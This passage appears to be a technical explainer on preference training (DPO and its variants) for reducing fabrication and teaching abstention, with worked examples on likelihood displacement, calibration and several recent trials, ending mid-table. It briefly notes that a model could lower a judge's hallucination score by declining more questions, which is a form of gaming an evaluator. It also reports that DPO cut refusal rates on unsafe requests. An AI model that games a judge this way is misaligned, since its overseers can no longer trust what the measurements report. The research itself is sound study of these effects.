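Kamath and colleagues then trained one model on hard negatives alone and another on hard negatives plus a hard positive for each of 591,753 captions. Adding hard positives raised the stricter score from 55.7% to 58.0% and reduced the share of examples in which the wrong caption scored between the two correct ones from 21.0% to 16.9%. However, the ordinary score fell from 73.9% to 69.0%. Training on hard positives without hard negatives caused the opposite failure, as the model learned to treat every change to a caption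 as irrelevant.

The hard positives also had to match the kind of edit. DAC-LLM had already been trained on alternative correct captions, but these were full rewrites and did not prevent the problem. Hard positives and negatives made only by swapping phrases helped less with replaced words, where the stricter score was 51.6%.

### How far the analogy reaches

A retriever ranks the candidates it receives. It has the passages about both Mia and Max Holdner, and their wording shows which one is about the right person. A model asked the birthday question has only the question and what it retained from training, so to abstain, it must judge whether it knows the date before any candidate exists.

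Pairs that contrast 1 April with 2 April are the closest to retrieval, because they supply both candidates. A mislabelled edit or a recognisable style can spoil these pairs in the same way. A lack of hard positives, which are correct answers in different words, can also spoil them. A model that sees only altered answers as negatives might also learn to reject "the first of April".

In abstention training, the equivalent of a false negative is a question that the model could answer but the developer has labeled unknown. Searching for the hardest unknown questions, where the model almost has the answer, would probably turn up many of these. The style problem may be worse, since "I don't know" is much easier to tell from a date than a machine-written passage is from a real one. The caption results suggest that unanswerable questions need to be paired with very similar answerable ones.

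The benefit of a nearer miss is harder to transfer to abstention training. A model that doesn't know Holdner's birthday should abstain whether it was about to say 2 April or 17 September, so moving the fabrication closer to the truth doesn't make that decision harder or more instructive. The question could make it harder, for instance if Holdner's name resembles a famous one. Winston's near misses also worked because each exposed a rule that holds for every arch, and birthdays follow no such rule.

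Ranking also depends only on the order of the scores, while abstention depends on their level, because the model should answer only when its chance of being right is high enough. DAC-LLM's training lowered the average score of the wrong captions from 0.226 to 0.134, but it also lowered that of the original, correct captions from 0.234 to 0.160. Results on the ordinary ranking test still improved greatly. A language model that similarly lost confidence in its correct answers would start declining questions it could have answered correctly.

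## What a preference loss does with a near-miss negative

Like the retrieval losses, direct preference optimization trains an order between candidates. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human ratings, which needs a second model to score the responses. For a question with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

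loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ] ).

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives response y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the frozen copy. Each logarithm measures how far a response's probability has risen or fallen since training began. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns the difference between the logarithms, called the margin, into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy.

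Only the margin enters the loss. Suppose that a model starts with a probability of 0.10 on Mia Holdner's true birthday, 1 April, and 0.40 on 2 April, and that the pair prefers the true date. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69, and both of these outcomes lower it to 0.58:

| Outcome | "1 April" (chosen) | "2 April" (rejected) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response rises | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.40 → 0.08 | log 10 |
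| Chosen response falls | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.40 → 0.02 | log 10 |

In the second outcome the true answer is half as likely as before, and other responses now hold 93% of the probability.

The gradient shows how training gets there. Writing r(y) for β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), it is

∇loss = −β · σ(r(y_l) − r(y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)].

Training moves the model against this gradient, so the bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ factor weights each pair. It starts at 0.5, shrinks as the margin grows and rises towards 1 as the margin falls below zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

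The margin depends on log probabilities, so cutting the rejected response's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 widens it as much as raising the chosen response's from 0.10 to 0.20, although the second change is ten times as large. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response can dominate training for this reason. If both responses lose probability, responses outside the pair must gain it.

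### One training step on five answers

To see where the probability goes, suppose the model has only five possible responses, each with its own raw score, or logit. The model converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Each training step below has size one, which is much larger than a real step but makes the effects visible.

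| Response | Before | Lower "2 April" only | Prefer "1 April" to "2 April" | Prefer "I don't know" to "2 April" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2 April" | 0.400 | 0.228 | 0.160 | 0.177 |
| "17 September" | 0.300 | 0.421 | 0.326 | 0.360 |
| "1 April" (true) | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.296 | 0.120 |
| "I don't know" | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.163 |
| Anything else | 0.150 | 0.181 | 0.163 | 0.180 |

A step that only lowers 2 April subtracts 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 from its logit and raises every other response's logit by that response's probability. The logit for 17 September therefore rises by 0.30, and the logit for "I don't know" rises by 0.05. Before rescaling, 17 September goes from 0.30 to 0.30 × e^0.30 = 0.405, and the five values add up to 0.962, so its new probability is 0.405/0.962 = 0.421. The most likely response is now a different fabrication, while the probability of "I don't know" has risen only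 from 0.05 to about 0.055.

When the step also raises a chosen response, the small additions cancel, leaving +1 on the chosen logit and −1 on the rejected one. With abstention as the chosen side, "I don't know" becomes 0.05 × e = 0.136 and 2 April becomes 0.40/e = 0.147. Dividing by the new total of 0.833 gives abstention a probability of 0.163. The probability of every response outside the pair rises by a fifth, and 17 September is now the most likely answer. A second step of the same size would raise abstention to 0.38, above 17 September at 0.31.

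Preferring 1 April nearly triples the probability of the true answer but leaves the probability of abstention at 0.054. Strong runners-up also occur outside this example. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so if it were trained against any one of them, it could still give another.

In this example the chosen response always becomes more likely, because its logit is independent of the others. A real model computes all its logits from the same parameters, so making one response less likely can also make a similar one less likely.

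### When the chosen response falls

Several groups had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) gave the first full account of this problem and named it likelihood displacement, defined as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss also falls. It can be harmless if the probability moves to responses that are just as good. The paper calls it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

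They showed this with about the simplest training possible. The model reads a statement and says in one word whether it agrees. After SFT on the chosen words, DPO trains the model on a single prompt with a single pair of words. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Pair | Chosen word's probability | Words with a different meaning that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
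| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Training on pairs of opposites could also make the chosen word less likely, but with less harmful results. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and other spellings of "yes" gained the most probability.

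This can happen because a model stores a vector for each word, and words with related meanings tend to have related vectors. Razin and colleagues prove that, when the chosen and rejected responses are single words, a third word gains in proportion to how well its vector lines up with the chosen vector minus the rejected one. For example, suppose "No" is chosen over "Never", and each word has a single value for negativity, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 1.2. The chosen value minus the rejected value is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Multiplying each word's value by −0.2 gives a change of +0.2 for "Yes", −0.2 for "No" and −0.24 for "Never". "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. Real word vectors have thousands of dimensions, and the experiments show that the same thing can happen with them.

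The effect also appeared when Razin and colleagues trained two chat models on a realistic task, refusing unsafe requests. They paired two of the model's own responses to each request and preferred refusals. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. Training only on pairs of two refusals caused the drop, as did training only on pairs of two harmful answers.

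The same problem could arise in abstention training. If a developer marks "I don't know" as preferred over "I'm not sure" because it is clearer, the pair resembles a pair of refusals, and training could shift probability to fabricated dates. However, Razin and colleagues trained refusals, not abstentions.

### Why near misses are exposed

A near-miss fabrication shares most of its words with the true answer. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what this does to a DPO step. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. To a first approximation, one small step changes them by

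chosen: C · (|g_w|² − g_w · g_l)

rejected: C · (g_w · g_l − |g_l|²),

where C is a positive number that depends on the step size, β and the weight. The product g_w · g_l is large when the two responses depend on the model's parameters in similar ways. If |g_w|² = 4, |g_l|² = 9 and g_w · g_l = 5, the chosen response changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4 (in units of C). Both fall, yet the margin grows by 3.

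Yuan and colleagues then analysed pairs of responses that differ in a single word in mid-sentence. Under simplifying assumptions, training makes the chosen word more likely but makes the shared words after it less likely, and this drop grows with the length of the shared ending. They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The probability of the chosen response rose when the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", fell when both continued with "sentiment", and fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

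The order of the words in a date could then matter. "April 1" and "April 2" differ only at the end, but in "1 April" and "2 April" the shared month comes after the difference, so training could make "April" less likely after "1". Longer shared endings are common in prose and code, where a fabricated detail often sits in the middle of an otherwise correct passage. DPO collapsed when Erfanian and colleagues tried it on near-miss code completions.

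Razin and colleagues' one-word pairs show that a difference at the end is not enough to protect the chosen response. Yuan and colleagues' proof for one-word responses holds the model's inner layers fixed and assumes that the model spreads its probability evenly over a set of words. Their experiment used opposites, "Positive" and "Negative", while the most damaging pairs in Razin and colleagues' study were near-synonyms.

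Nor does overlap in wording predict displacement well on ordinary data. Razin and colleagues proposed a measure based on the model's internal vectors instead, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|².

H_w is the sum of the vectors that the model computes before each word of the chosen response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher CHES score means the two responses are more similar and predicts more displacement. In three models trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, the probability of the chosen responses always fell more for groups with higher scores, and it rose for groups with the lowest scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, barely predicted these changes.

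That finding should make near misses less worrying, since training on UltraFeedback pairs with short edit distances did not generally make the chosen response less likely. But most paired responses in UltraFeedback are not controlled edits of each other. For a true near miss, H_w and H_l are almost the same, so the two terms of the score nearly cancel. Two quite different responses of similar length would usually score well below zero.

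### Whether abstention is a safer chosen response

"I don't know" has little in common with "2 April", so this pair should be less prone to likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues' results on unsafe requests support this indirectly. After adjusting for length, they found that pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers.

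But length can undo the advantage. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with invented totals of (3, 1) for "1 April", (3, 1.5) for "2 April" and (1, 3) for "I don't know".

| Chosen | Rejected | CHES |
|---|---|---|
| "1 April" | "2 April" | (9 + 1.5) − 10 = 0.5 |
| "I don't know" | "2 April" | (3 + 4.5) − 10 = −2.5 |
| "I don't know" | A fabrication with twice the total, (6, 3) | (6 + 9) − 10 = 5 |

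Longer responses add more hidden vectors to the total. More than 99% of the products between hidden vectors were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response usually raises the score. A three-word abstention paired with a fabricated biography could therefore be at risk. A developer can reduce the difference in length by shortening the fabrication or writing a fuller abstention, such as one that names the missing fact.

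DPO also can't teach a response to which the frozen copy gives almost no probability, according to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), which concerns models that describe images. In the five-answer example, one step roughly triples the probability of abstention. If "I don't know" had started at 0.0001, the same step would have raised it only to about 0.0004. The paper's solution is to run SFT on the desired responses first and start DPO from the resulting model.

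Even when the chosen response is an abstention, which is very different from the fabrication, making 2 April less likely should also make other dates less likely, because they are similar responses to the same question. This helps when the model doesn't know the birthday, since other guesses, such as 17 September, should become less likely too. When the model does know, the correct answer, 1 April, may also become less likely, causing over-abstention. So the similarity that puts a true answer at risk when it is the chosen response could make pairs with abstention more effective, if the developer has correctly judged what the model knows.

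### Negatives the model would rarely produce

An on-policy negative is a wrong answer sampled from the model being trained, so the model gives it some probability. But the model might almost never produce a near miss generated by a rule or another model.

Suppose that the model in the five-answer example gives 3 April a probability of 0.001, taken from "anything else". A unit step that lowers only 3 April has these effects:

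| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "3 April" | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| "2 April" | 0.400 | 0.446 |
| "17 September" | 0.300 | 0.303 |
| "1 April" (true) | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| "I don't know" | 0.050 | 0.039 |

The step adds 0.40 to the logit of 2 April and only 0.05 to that of "I don't know". Because 3 April has almost no probability to lose, 2 April gains at the expense of the other answers. Training against 3 April, a fabrication the model never made, has therefore made its usual fabrication more likely. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect. Adding a chosen response would cancel the effect in the five-answer example, but only partly in real models, because the two responses no longer share a context after the first word that differs.

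*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports a similar result in image description. Fabrications that dominated a model's output before training still dominated after training on responses from other sources, while training on the model's own responses suppressed them directly. Ren's remedy is to first run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, which makes the rejected ones more likely, and then run DPO to push them down. For fabrications, this means teaching the model false answers and relying on DPO to remove them.

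On-policy negatives don't prevent displacement. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the models generated the refusals themselves, and refusal rates still fell sharply. Sampling from the model avoids lowering the probability of responses it would never give, but it can produce pairs whose two responses are too similar.

One-step calculations may also be a poor guide to a whole training run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, saved copies of a model during training and measured whether the chosen and rejected parts of each update moved it towards the answers it gave at the end. When they trained only against unwanted responses, the updates consistently moved the model towards those final answers. In DPO on UltraFeedback, the rejected responses had no such effect on prompts like those in training, and most of the movement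 came from the chosen responses. On a related set of prompts, the rejected responses first pushed the model away from its final answers and later towards them.

This makes it hard to predict where the probability removed from a fabrication will go. If Wang and colleagues' results carry over to factual questions, whether the chosen response is a true answer or "I don't know" should matter more than which fabrication is rejected, at least on questions like those in training. Their measure doesn't show whether the final answers were good.

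### Remedies

The most direct remedy adds an SFT term, −log π(y_w), to the loss, so that a fall in the chosen response costs something even when the margin grows. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, the term multiplies the influence of the chosen gradient by some factor k above 1. Take the earlier example, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and a product of 5:

| k | Change in chosen response | Change in rejected response |
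|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | 4 − 5 = −1 | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| 1.5 | 6 − 5 = +1 | 7.5 − 9 = −1.5 |
| 2 | 8 − 5 = +3 | 10 − 9 = +1 |

A moderate SFT term fixes the problem here, but a stronger one raises the fabrication as well.

DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its starting probability. It does this by subtracting λ · max(0, log(π_ref(y_w)/π(y_w))) inside the σ function. In the opening example, the outcome in which the probability of 1 April doubled keeps its loss of 0.58. With λ = 1, the loss for the outcome in which it halved rises to 0.95, so the two losses are no longer equal. On a set of summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen responses consistently rose under DPO-Positive and under losses with an SFT term.

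Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combined SFT and preference training in a single stage with no frozen copy. They had noticed that SFT on chosen responses alone also made the rejected ones more likely, which they attributed to the lack of any penalty for rejected responses in the SFT loss. Their loss is

loss = −log P(y_w) − λ log σ( log [odds(y_w)/odds(y_l)] ), with odds(y) = P(y)/(1 − P(y)).

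P(y) is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's words, so that long responses aren't penalised for their length. If P is 0.10 for 1 April and 0.40 for 2 April, their odds are 1/9 and 2/3, a ratio of 1/6. The σ function turns this ratio into 1/7, so the penalty is log 7 = 1.95. With λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for one of their main models, the SFT term adds 2.30 to the loss and the penalty adds only 0.19. *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of preference losses, accordingly groups ORPO with methods that add an SFT term. Hong and colleagues tested ORPO on general instruction-following, where it did well, but not on fabrication.

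All three methods protect the probability of the chosen response, whatever that response is. If it is "I don't know", the SFT term trains the model to abstain on every question in the set. This does no harm if the model knows none of the answers, but it increases the harm from mistakenly including a question the model can answer.

Filtering changes the data rather than the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This prevented the fall in refusals and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. For pairs that prefer a true answer to a fabrication, such a filter would work against the purpose of the data, because it would probably remove the nearest misses among the first. Yuan and colleagues suggest applying the preference loss mainly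 to the words that distinguish the two responses, which suits near misses better.

Researchers were still looking for better fixes in 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how the loss ties the model to its frozen copy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing to directions of high curvature in the loss, and changes the training algorithm to avoid them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, from September 2026, still calls displacement a critical issue and links it to pairs of similar responses.

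### Confidence after DPO

Abstention also depends on whether the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared three kinds of training on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, using the same questions and target answers from seven benchmarks. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the model's answer. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

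| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. SFT improved both by a wide margin. Xie and colleagues attribute this to SFT's objective, which rewards probabilities that match the frequencies in the data, while DPO rewards only a gap between two responses. DPO also lowered calibration error, which they attribute to higher accuracy, but they still conclude that DPO degraded confidence.

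The fall in average AUROC also comes almost entirely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. Without GSM8K, the average is 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. On TriviaQA, the general-knowledge test closest to the birthday question, AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.851, though SFT raised it to 0.908.

DPO didn't give the model a usable range of confidence on TriviaQA. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence. After DPO, the fifth group had an average confidence of 0.29 and the sixth 1.00, although only 62% of the sixth group's answers were right. After SFT, the fifth and sixth groups had average confidences of 0.46 and 0.64 and accuracies of 44% and 64%. Depending on the penalty for errors, a developer might want the model to abstain below 50% or below 75% confidence. Either threshold could be set on the SFT model, but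 on the DPO model both would pick out nearly the same questions.

The comparison used random wrong labels as the rejected responses for multiple-choice and self-assessment questions, and empty strings for GSM8K and TriviaQA, so it does not test near-miss fabrications. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, those DPO pairs taught the model to prefer a correct answer to an empty one, which is closer to training against abstention than against fabrication.

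## Trials that pair a fabrication with a true answer

Four recent trials trained models to prefer a true answer to a fabrication, as in the pair with 1 April preferred to 2 April. They covered detecting fabrications, answering general questions, completing code and solving mathematics problems. None of them counted how often the model abstained. Their evidence is mostly about whether near-miss fabrications make useful negatives and which training losses can use them.

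### Detectors trained on curated fabrications

In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit and colleagues trained HaluCheck, a pair of small models that label an answer as true or hallucinated. They ran DPO on Llama-3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using 17,000 pairs, 9,000 from MedHallu and 8,000 from HaluEval. In each pair, the true answer was the chosen response and the fabrication was the rejected one. They dropped fabrications with a MiniCheck support score below 0.25 and trained on the rest in a curriculum from easy to hard. As they describe it, the models were trained on pairs of answers but tested on labeling single answers.

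The table gives results on MedHallu. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, and recall is the share of false answers that the detector flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Detector | F1 | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, before training | 0.108 | 0.406 | 0.494 |
| HaluCheck 1B | 0.664 | 0.511 | 0.527 |
| Calls every answer false | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
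| Llama-3.2 3B, before training | 0.499 | 0.696 | 0.566 |
| HaluCheck 3B | 0.759 | 0.845 | 0.782 |
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.772 |

The third row shows what a hypothetical detector would score by calling every answer false on a set with equal numbers of true and false answers. HaluCheck 1B scores almost the same. Its scores imply that it flagged about 95% of the fabrications but also about 91% of the true answers. Before training, the model had flagged only about 6% of the fabrications. Training mostly shifted the model from accepting answers to rejecting them, which multiplied F1 by six but raised accuracy by only three points. On HaluEval, the 1B model's accuracy was 0.468, which is below chance.

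HaluCheck 3B learned to tell the two kinds of answer apart. It flagged about 69% of the fabrications and 13% of the true answers, and it slightly outscored GPT-4o on this test. Its accuracy rose less on HaluEval, from 0.732 to 0.767.

Pandit and colleagues also trained both models on ordinary failed answers instead of curated fabrications. They collected these by asking a language model the questions and keeping its wrong answers, but they don't name the model, so the failed answers may not be on-policy. The 3B detector reached an accuracy of 0.717 with failed answers and 0.782 with curated fabrications. (Their table for this comparison gives HaluCheck 3B's F1 as 0.729, but only the 0.759 above is consistent with its precision and accuracy.) The 1B detector was close to chance with either kind of negative.

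The advantage at 3B may come from learning the fabrications' style rather than from their difficulty, since the same process generated the curated fabrications and the test fabrications. HaluCheck seems to learn features specific to each dataset. The 3B model trained on MedHallu alone had an accuracy of 0.593 on HaluEval, compared with 0.732 for the untrained model. Training on both datasets transferred better, raising accuracy on three other test sets by 2.5 to 6.4 points.

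The curriculum raised the 3B model's F1 on MedHallu from 0.694 to 0.759 compared with random selection, about as much as the curated fabrications did. It's unclear which order produced this gain, because Pandit and colleagues sort fabrications from low to high support scores in the paper's appendix but describe the reverse on their project page.

HaluCheck had to choose between two verdicts, with no option to abstain. Pandit and colleagues had offered other detectors a "not sure" option in the paper that introduced MedHallu. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.795, but it gave a verdict on only 34% of the questions. The untrained Llama-3.2 3B rose from 0.499 to 0.581 and gave a verdict on 86%. Offering HaluCheck the same option would have shown whether training on fabrications made it more likely to abstain. But a model that can reject "2 April" when someone else proposes it might still guess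 a date when asked for one.

### Flipped labels and a margin of 100

Chaduvula and colleagues trained models to give better answers themselves. Their method, F-DPO, uses true-or-hallucinated labels to change DPO in two ways. If the preferred response in a pair is hallucinated and the other is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then demands a larger margin whenever a factual response is paired with a hallucinated one:

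loss = −log σ(β(m − λ)).

Here m is the usual DPO margin, and λ is 100 in the main experiments. When both responses in a pair have the same label, λ is zero and the loss is plain DPO.

Setting λ to 100 changes the weight on each pair's gradient from σ(−βm), as in plain DPO, to σ(β(λ − m)). Chaduvula and colleagues don't report β, so the table assumes 0.1, the value HaluCheck used.

| Margin m | Weight in plain DPO | Weight at λ = 20 | Weight at λ = 100 |
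|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

At a margin of 10, the chosen response has already gained on the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. Plain DPO has reduced the pair's weight by then, but F-DPO still gives it full weight. The frozen copy of the model affects the gradient only through this weight, so once the weight is stuck at 1, the copy no longer restrains training on these pairs. Rafailov and colleagues had found that models could degenerate without the weight. That didn't happen here, perhaps because the learning rate was low and 25,000 of the 45,000 pairs still used plain DPO. The table also suggests why Chaduvula and colleagues found little benefit in raising λ above 100, since the weight can't exceed 1.

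They tested seven models on held-out questions from their own data and on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general instructions. These are the percentages of answers that counted as hallucinated:

| Model | Own data: untrained | Own data: DPO | Own data: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: untrained | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
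| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

On the study's own data, plain DPO made five of the seven models worse, while F-DPO improved all but Gemma-2-2B. F-DPO's gains mostly disappeared on AlpacaEval, where there was less room for improvement. Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the study's data, got worse on AlpacaEval.

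These rates depend on GPT-4o-mini, which rated each answer's factuality from 0 to 10 without a reference answer. Answers that scored below 5 counted as hallucinated. GPT-4o-mini had also labelled the training data, so the trained models may have learned what it tends to accept. On a sample, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.8. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, provided an independent check. Qwen2.5-14B's multiple-choice accuracy on it rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, while plain DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

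Refusals can also get high factuality scores. In one example, GPT-4o-mini gave a 9 to a refusal to help break encryption and a 1 to a text that went along with the request. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by declining more questions, and Chaduvula and colleagues didn't count refusals or abstentions. Widespread declining seems unlikely, though, because helpfulness ratings on the researchers' own data rose for all seven models. On AlpacaEval, helpfulness barely changed for most models. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 8.21 to 8.00, and the share of inadequate answers rose from 4% to 6%.

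Both parts of the method contributed. For Qwen2.5-14B, flipping alone lowered DPO's rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, the margin alone to 3.2%, and the two together to 0.8%. For Gemma-2-9B, however, flipping alone was slightly better than the combination. Removing pairs with two hallucinated responses, which teach a model to prefer one falsehood to another, helped two of five models and hurt three.

No experiment removed only the synthetic fabrications, so the improvement could come from corrected labels and heavier weighting rather than from near misses. The method could also strengthen the strict labelling rule's bias against abstention, because F-DPO could train at full weight against any "I don't know" that the rule marked as hallucinated.

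### The same pairs under three losses

Erfanian and colleagues give the clearest comparison of losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same set of nearly 100,000 pairs, each with a programmer's line and a near-miss fabrication. SFT used only the programmer's line, while ORPO and DPO used both. They tested the models on *Delulu*, which has 1,950 gaps to fill, and counted a completion as correct only if it matched the original exactly. Some models wrote the right line and then kept going, so the researchers also scored the output after cutting it to the number of lines in the original.

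| Training | 7B | 7B, cut to length | 3B | 3B, cut to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 48.8 | 45.9 | 52.0 |
| SFT on the true line | 61.7 | 61.8 | 58.7 | 59.2 |
| ORPO | 62.4 | 62.4 | 59.7 | 59.9 |
| DPO | 24.2 | 25.8 | 13.3 | 16.9 |

SFT gained 18.8 points at 7B without training on any fabrications. About 6 of those points may reflect learning where to stop, because cutting the untrained model's output short gains that much. Using ORPO to train directly on the fabrications added another 0.7 points, which is about the difference between two test runs of the same SFT model. The SFT term often dominates ORPO's loss, so the similar result is unsurprising.

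Erfanian and colleagues argue that SFT did so well because it trained on difficult gaps identified using the fabrications. But their main SFT run didn't select gaps by fool rate, so it can't support this argument. It mainly shows that these models improve when trained on real code.

A second experiment has a similar problem. They ran SFT separately on about 32,000 rows for each type of fabrication. Training on the rows for invented methods, extra parameters and undefined variables gave scores of 57.3, 57.0 and 57.1. They attribute the similarity to all three types teaching the model not to invent names, but SFT did not use the invented names. The targets for these three types were ordinary lines from the same pool of gaps, so similar scores would be expected. Only the import rows had a different kind of target, because the gap had been moved to an import line. Training on those rows alone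 gave a score of 25.5.

#### Why DPO failed

DPO lowered the 7B model's score by 18.7 points. Erfanian and colleagues attribute the drop to the need to stop at the right place when completing code, which SFT teaches directly. DPO only trains the model to separate the two lines, which it can do by favouring output that runs past the end of the gap.

The models did write too much. Cutting the extra text raised the 7B model's average character-level similarity to the true line from 0.36 to 0.62. But its exact-match score rose by only 1.6 points, so most of the errors were in the lines themselves.

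Likelihood displacement could explain both problems. DPO can make shared text less likely, and here that text would include the marker that ends the completion. This is a guess, because Erfanian and colleagues didn't track the probability of the true lines. They also don't report the value of β, so poorly chosen settings could be the cause.

DPO did beat SFT on a set of Python completion tests. The 3B model scored 19.5 on multi-line gaps and 47.2 on random gaps when trained with DPO, compared with 11.0 and 41.7 when trained with SFT. The multi-line and random-gap sets have only 118 and 127 items, respectively. SFT had taught the small model to write short completions, which cut its multi-line score from 27.1 to 11.0.

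#### Whether harder fabrications helped

To test whether harder fabrications make better training data, Erfanian and colleagues drew three sets of 5,000 rows with the same mix of languages and edit types. Judging by the row counts, the easy set contained fabrications that fooled at most one of the three judges, the medium set those that fooled two, and the hard set those that fooled all three. The 7B model scored 32.7 after training on the easy set, 37.4 on the medium set and 37.7 on the hard set. Scores on import lines rose most, from 36.9 to 44.9.

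This is weak evidence for hard negatives. All three scores are below the untrained model's 42.9. Training again used only the true lines, so no fabrication served as a negative, and the comparison is between gaps where a fabrication is easy to spot and gaps where it is hard to spot. In earlier runs with 16,589 rows per set, the three scores were within a point of each other.

The results also vary for reasons other than difficulty. In a separate experiment on dataset size, a random sample of 5,000 rows from the same pool scored only 18.7, although a mix of easy and hard rows should score between the easy and hard sets. Unless some unreported setting changed, scores can vary between training samples or runs by more than the five-point effect of difficulty.

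Exact match gives an empty completion the same score as an invented function. The trial therefore measures how often a model writes the right line, but not whether it would abstain when the file doesn't contain enough information to determine that line.

### Convincing but wrong solutions

In mathematics, a near miss can be an orderly solution that reaches the wrong result. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write such solutions. They used reinforcement learning with the usual goal reversed:

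| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Well formed, wrong result | 1 + 0.5R + 0.5C |
| Well formed, right result | 0.5C |
| Badly formed | −1 |

R is a quality score from a model trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and C is a language model's rating of the reasoning. Both run from 0 to 1. The generator therefore gets the highest reward for wrong solutions that look right. The penalty for bad form stops it from leaving out the result as an easy way to be wrong.

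They then ran DPO on three models that had already had reinforcement learning in mathematics. The chosen responses were each model's own correct solutions. The rejected ones came from the new generator or from one of two alternatives: sampled wrong solutions, and a generator trained with a simpler reward based on a language model's judgement. The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks. (The averages in the paper are lower because they divide the seven scores by eight.)

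| Rejected solutions | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
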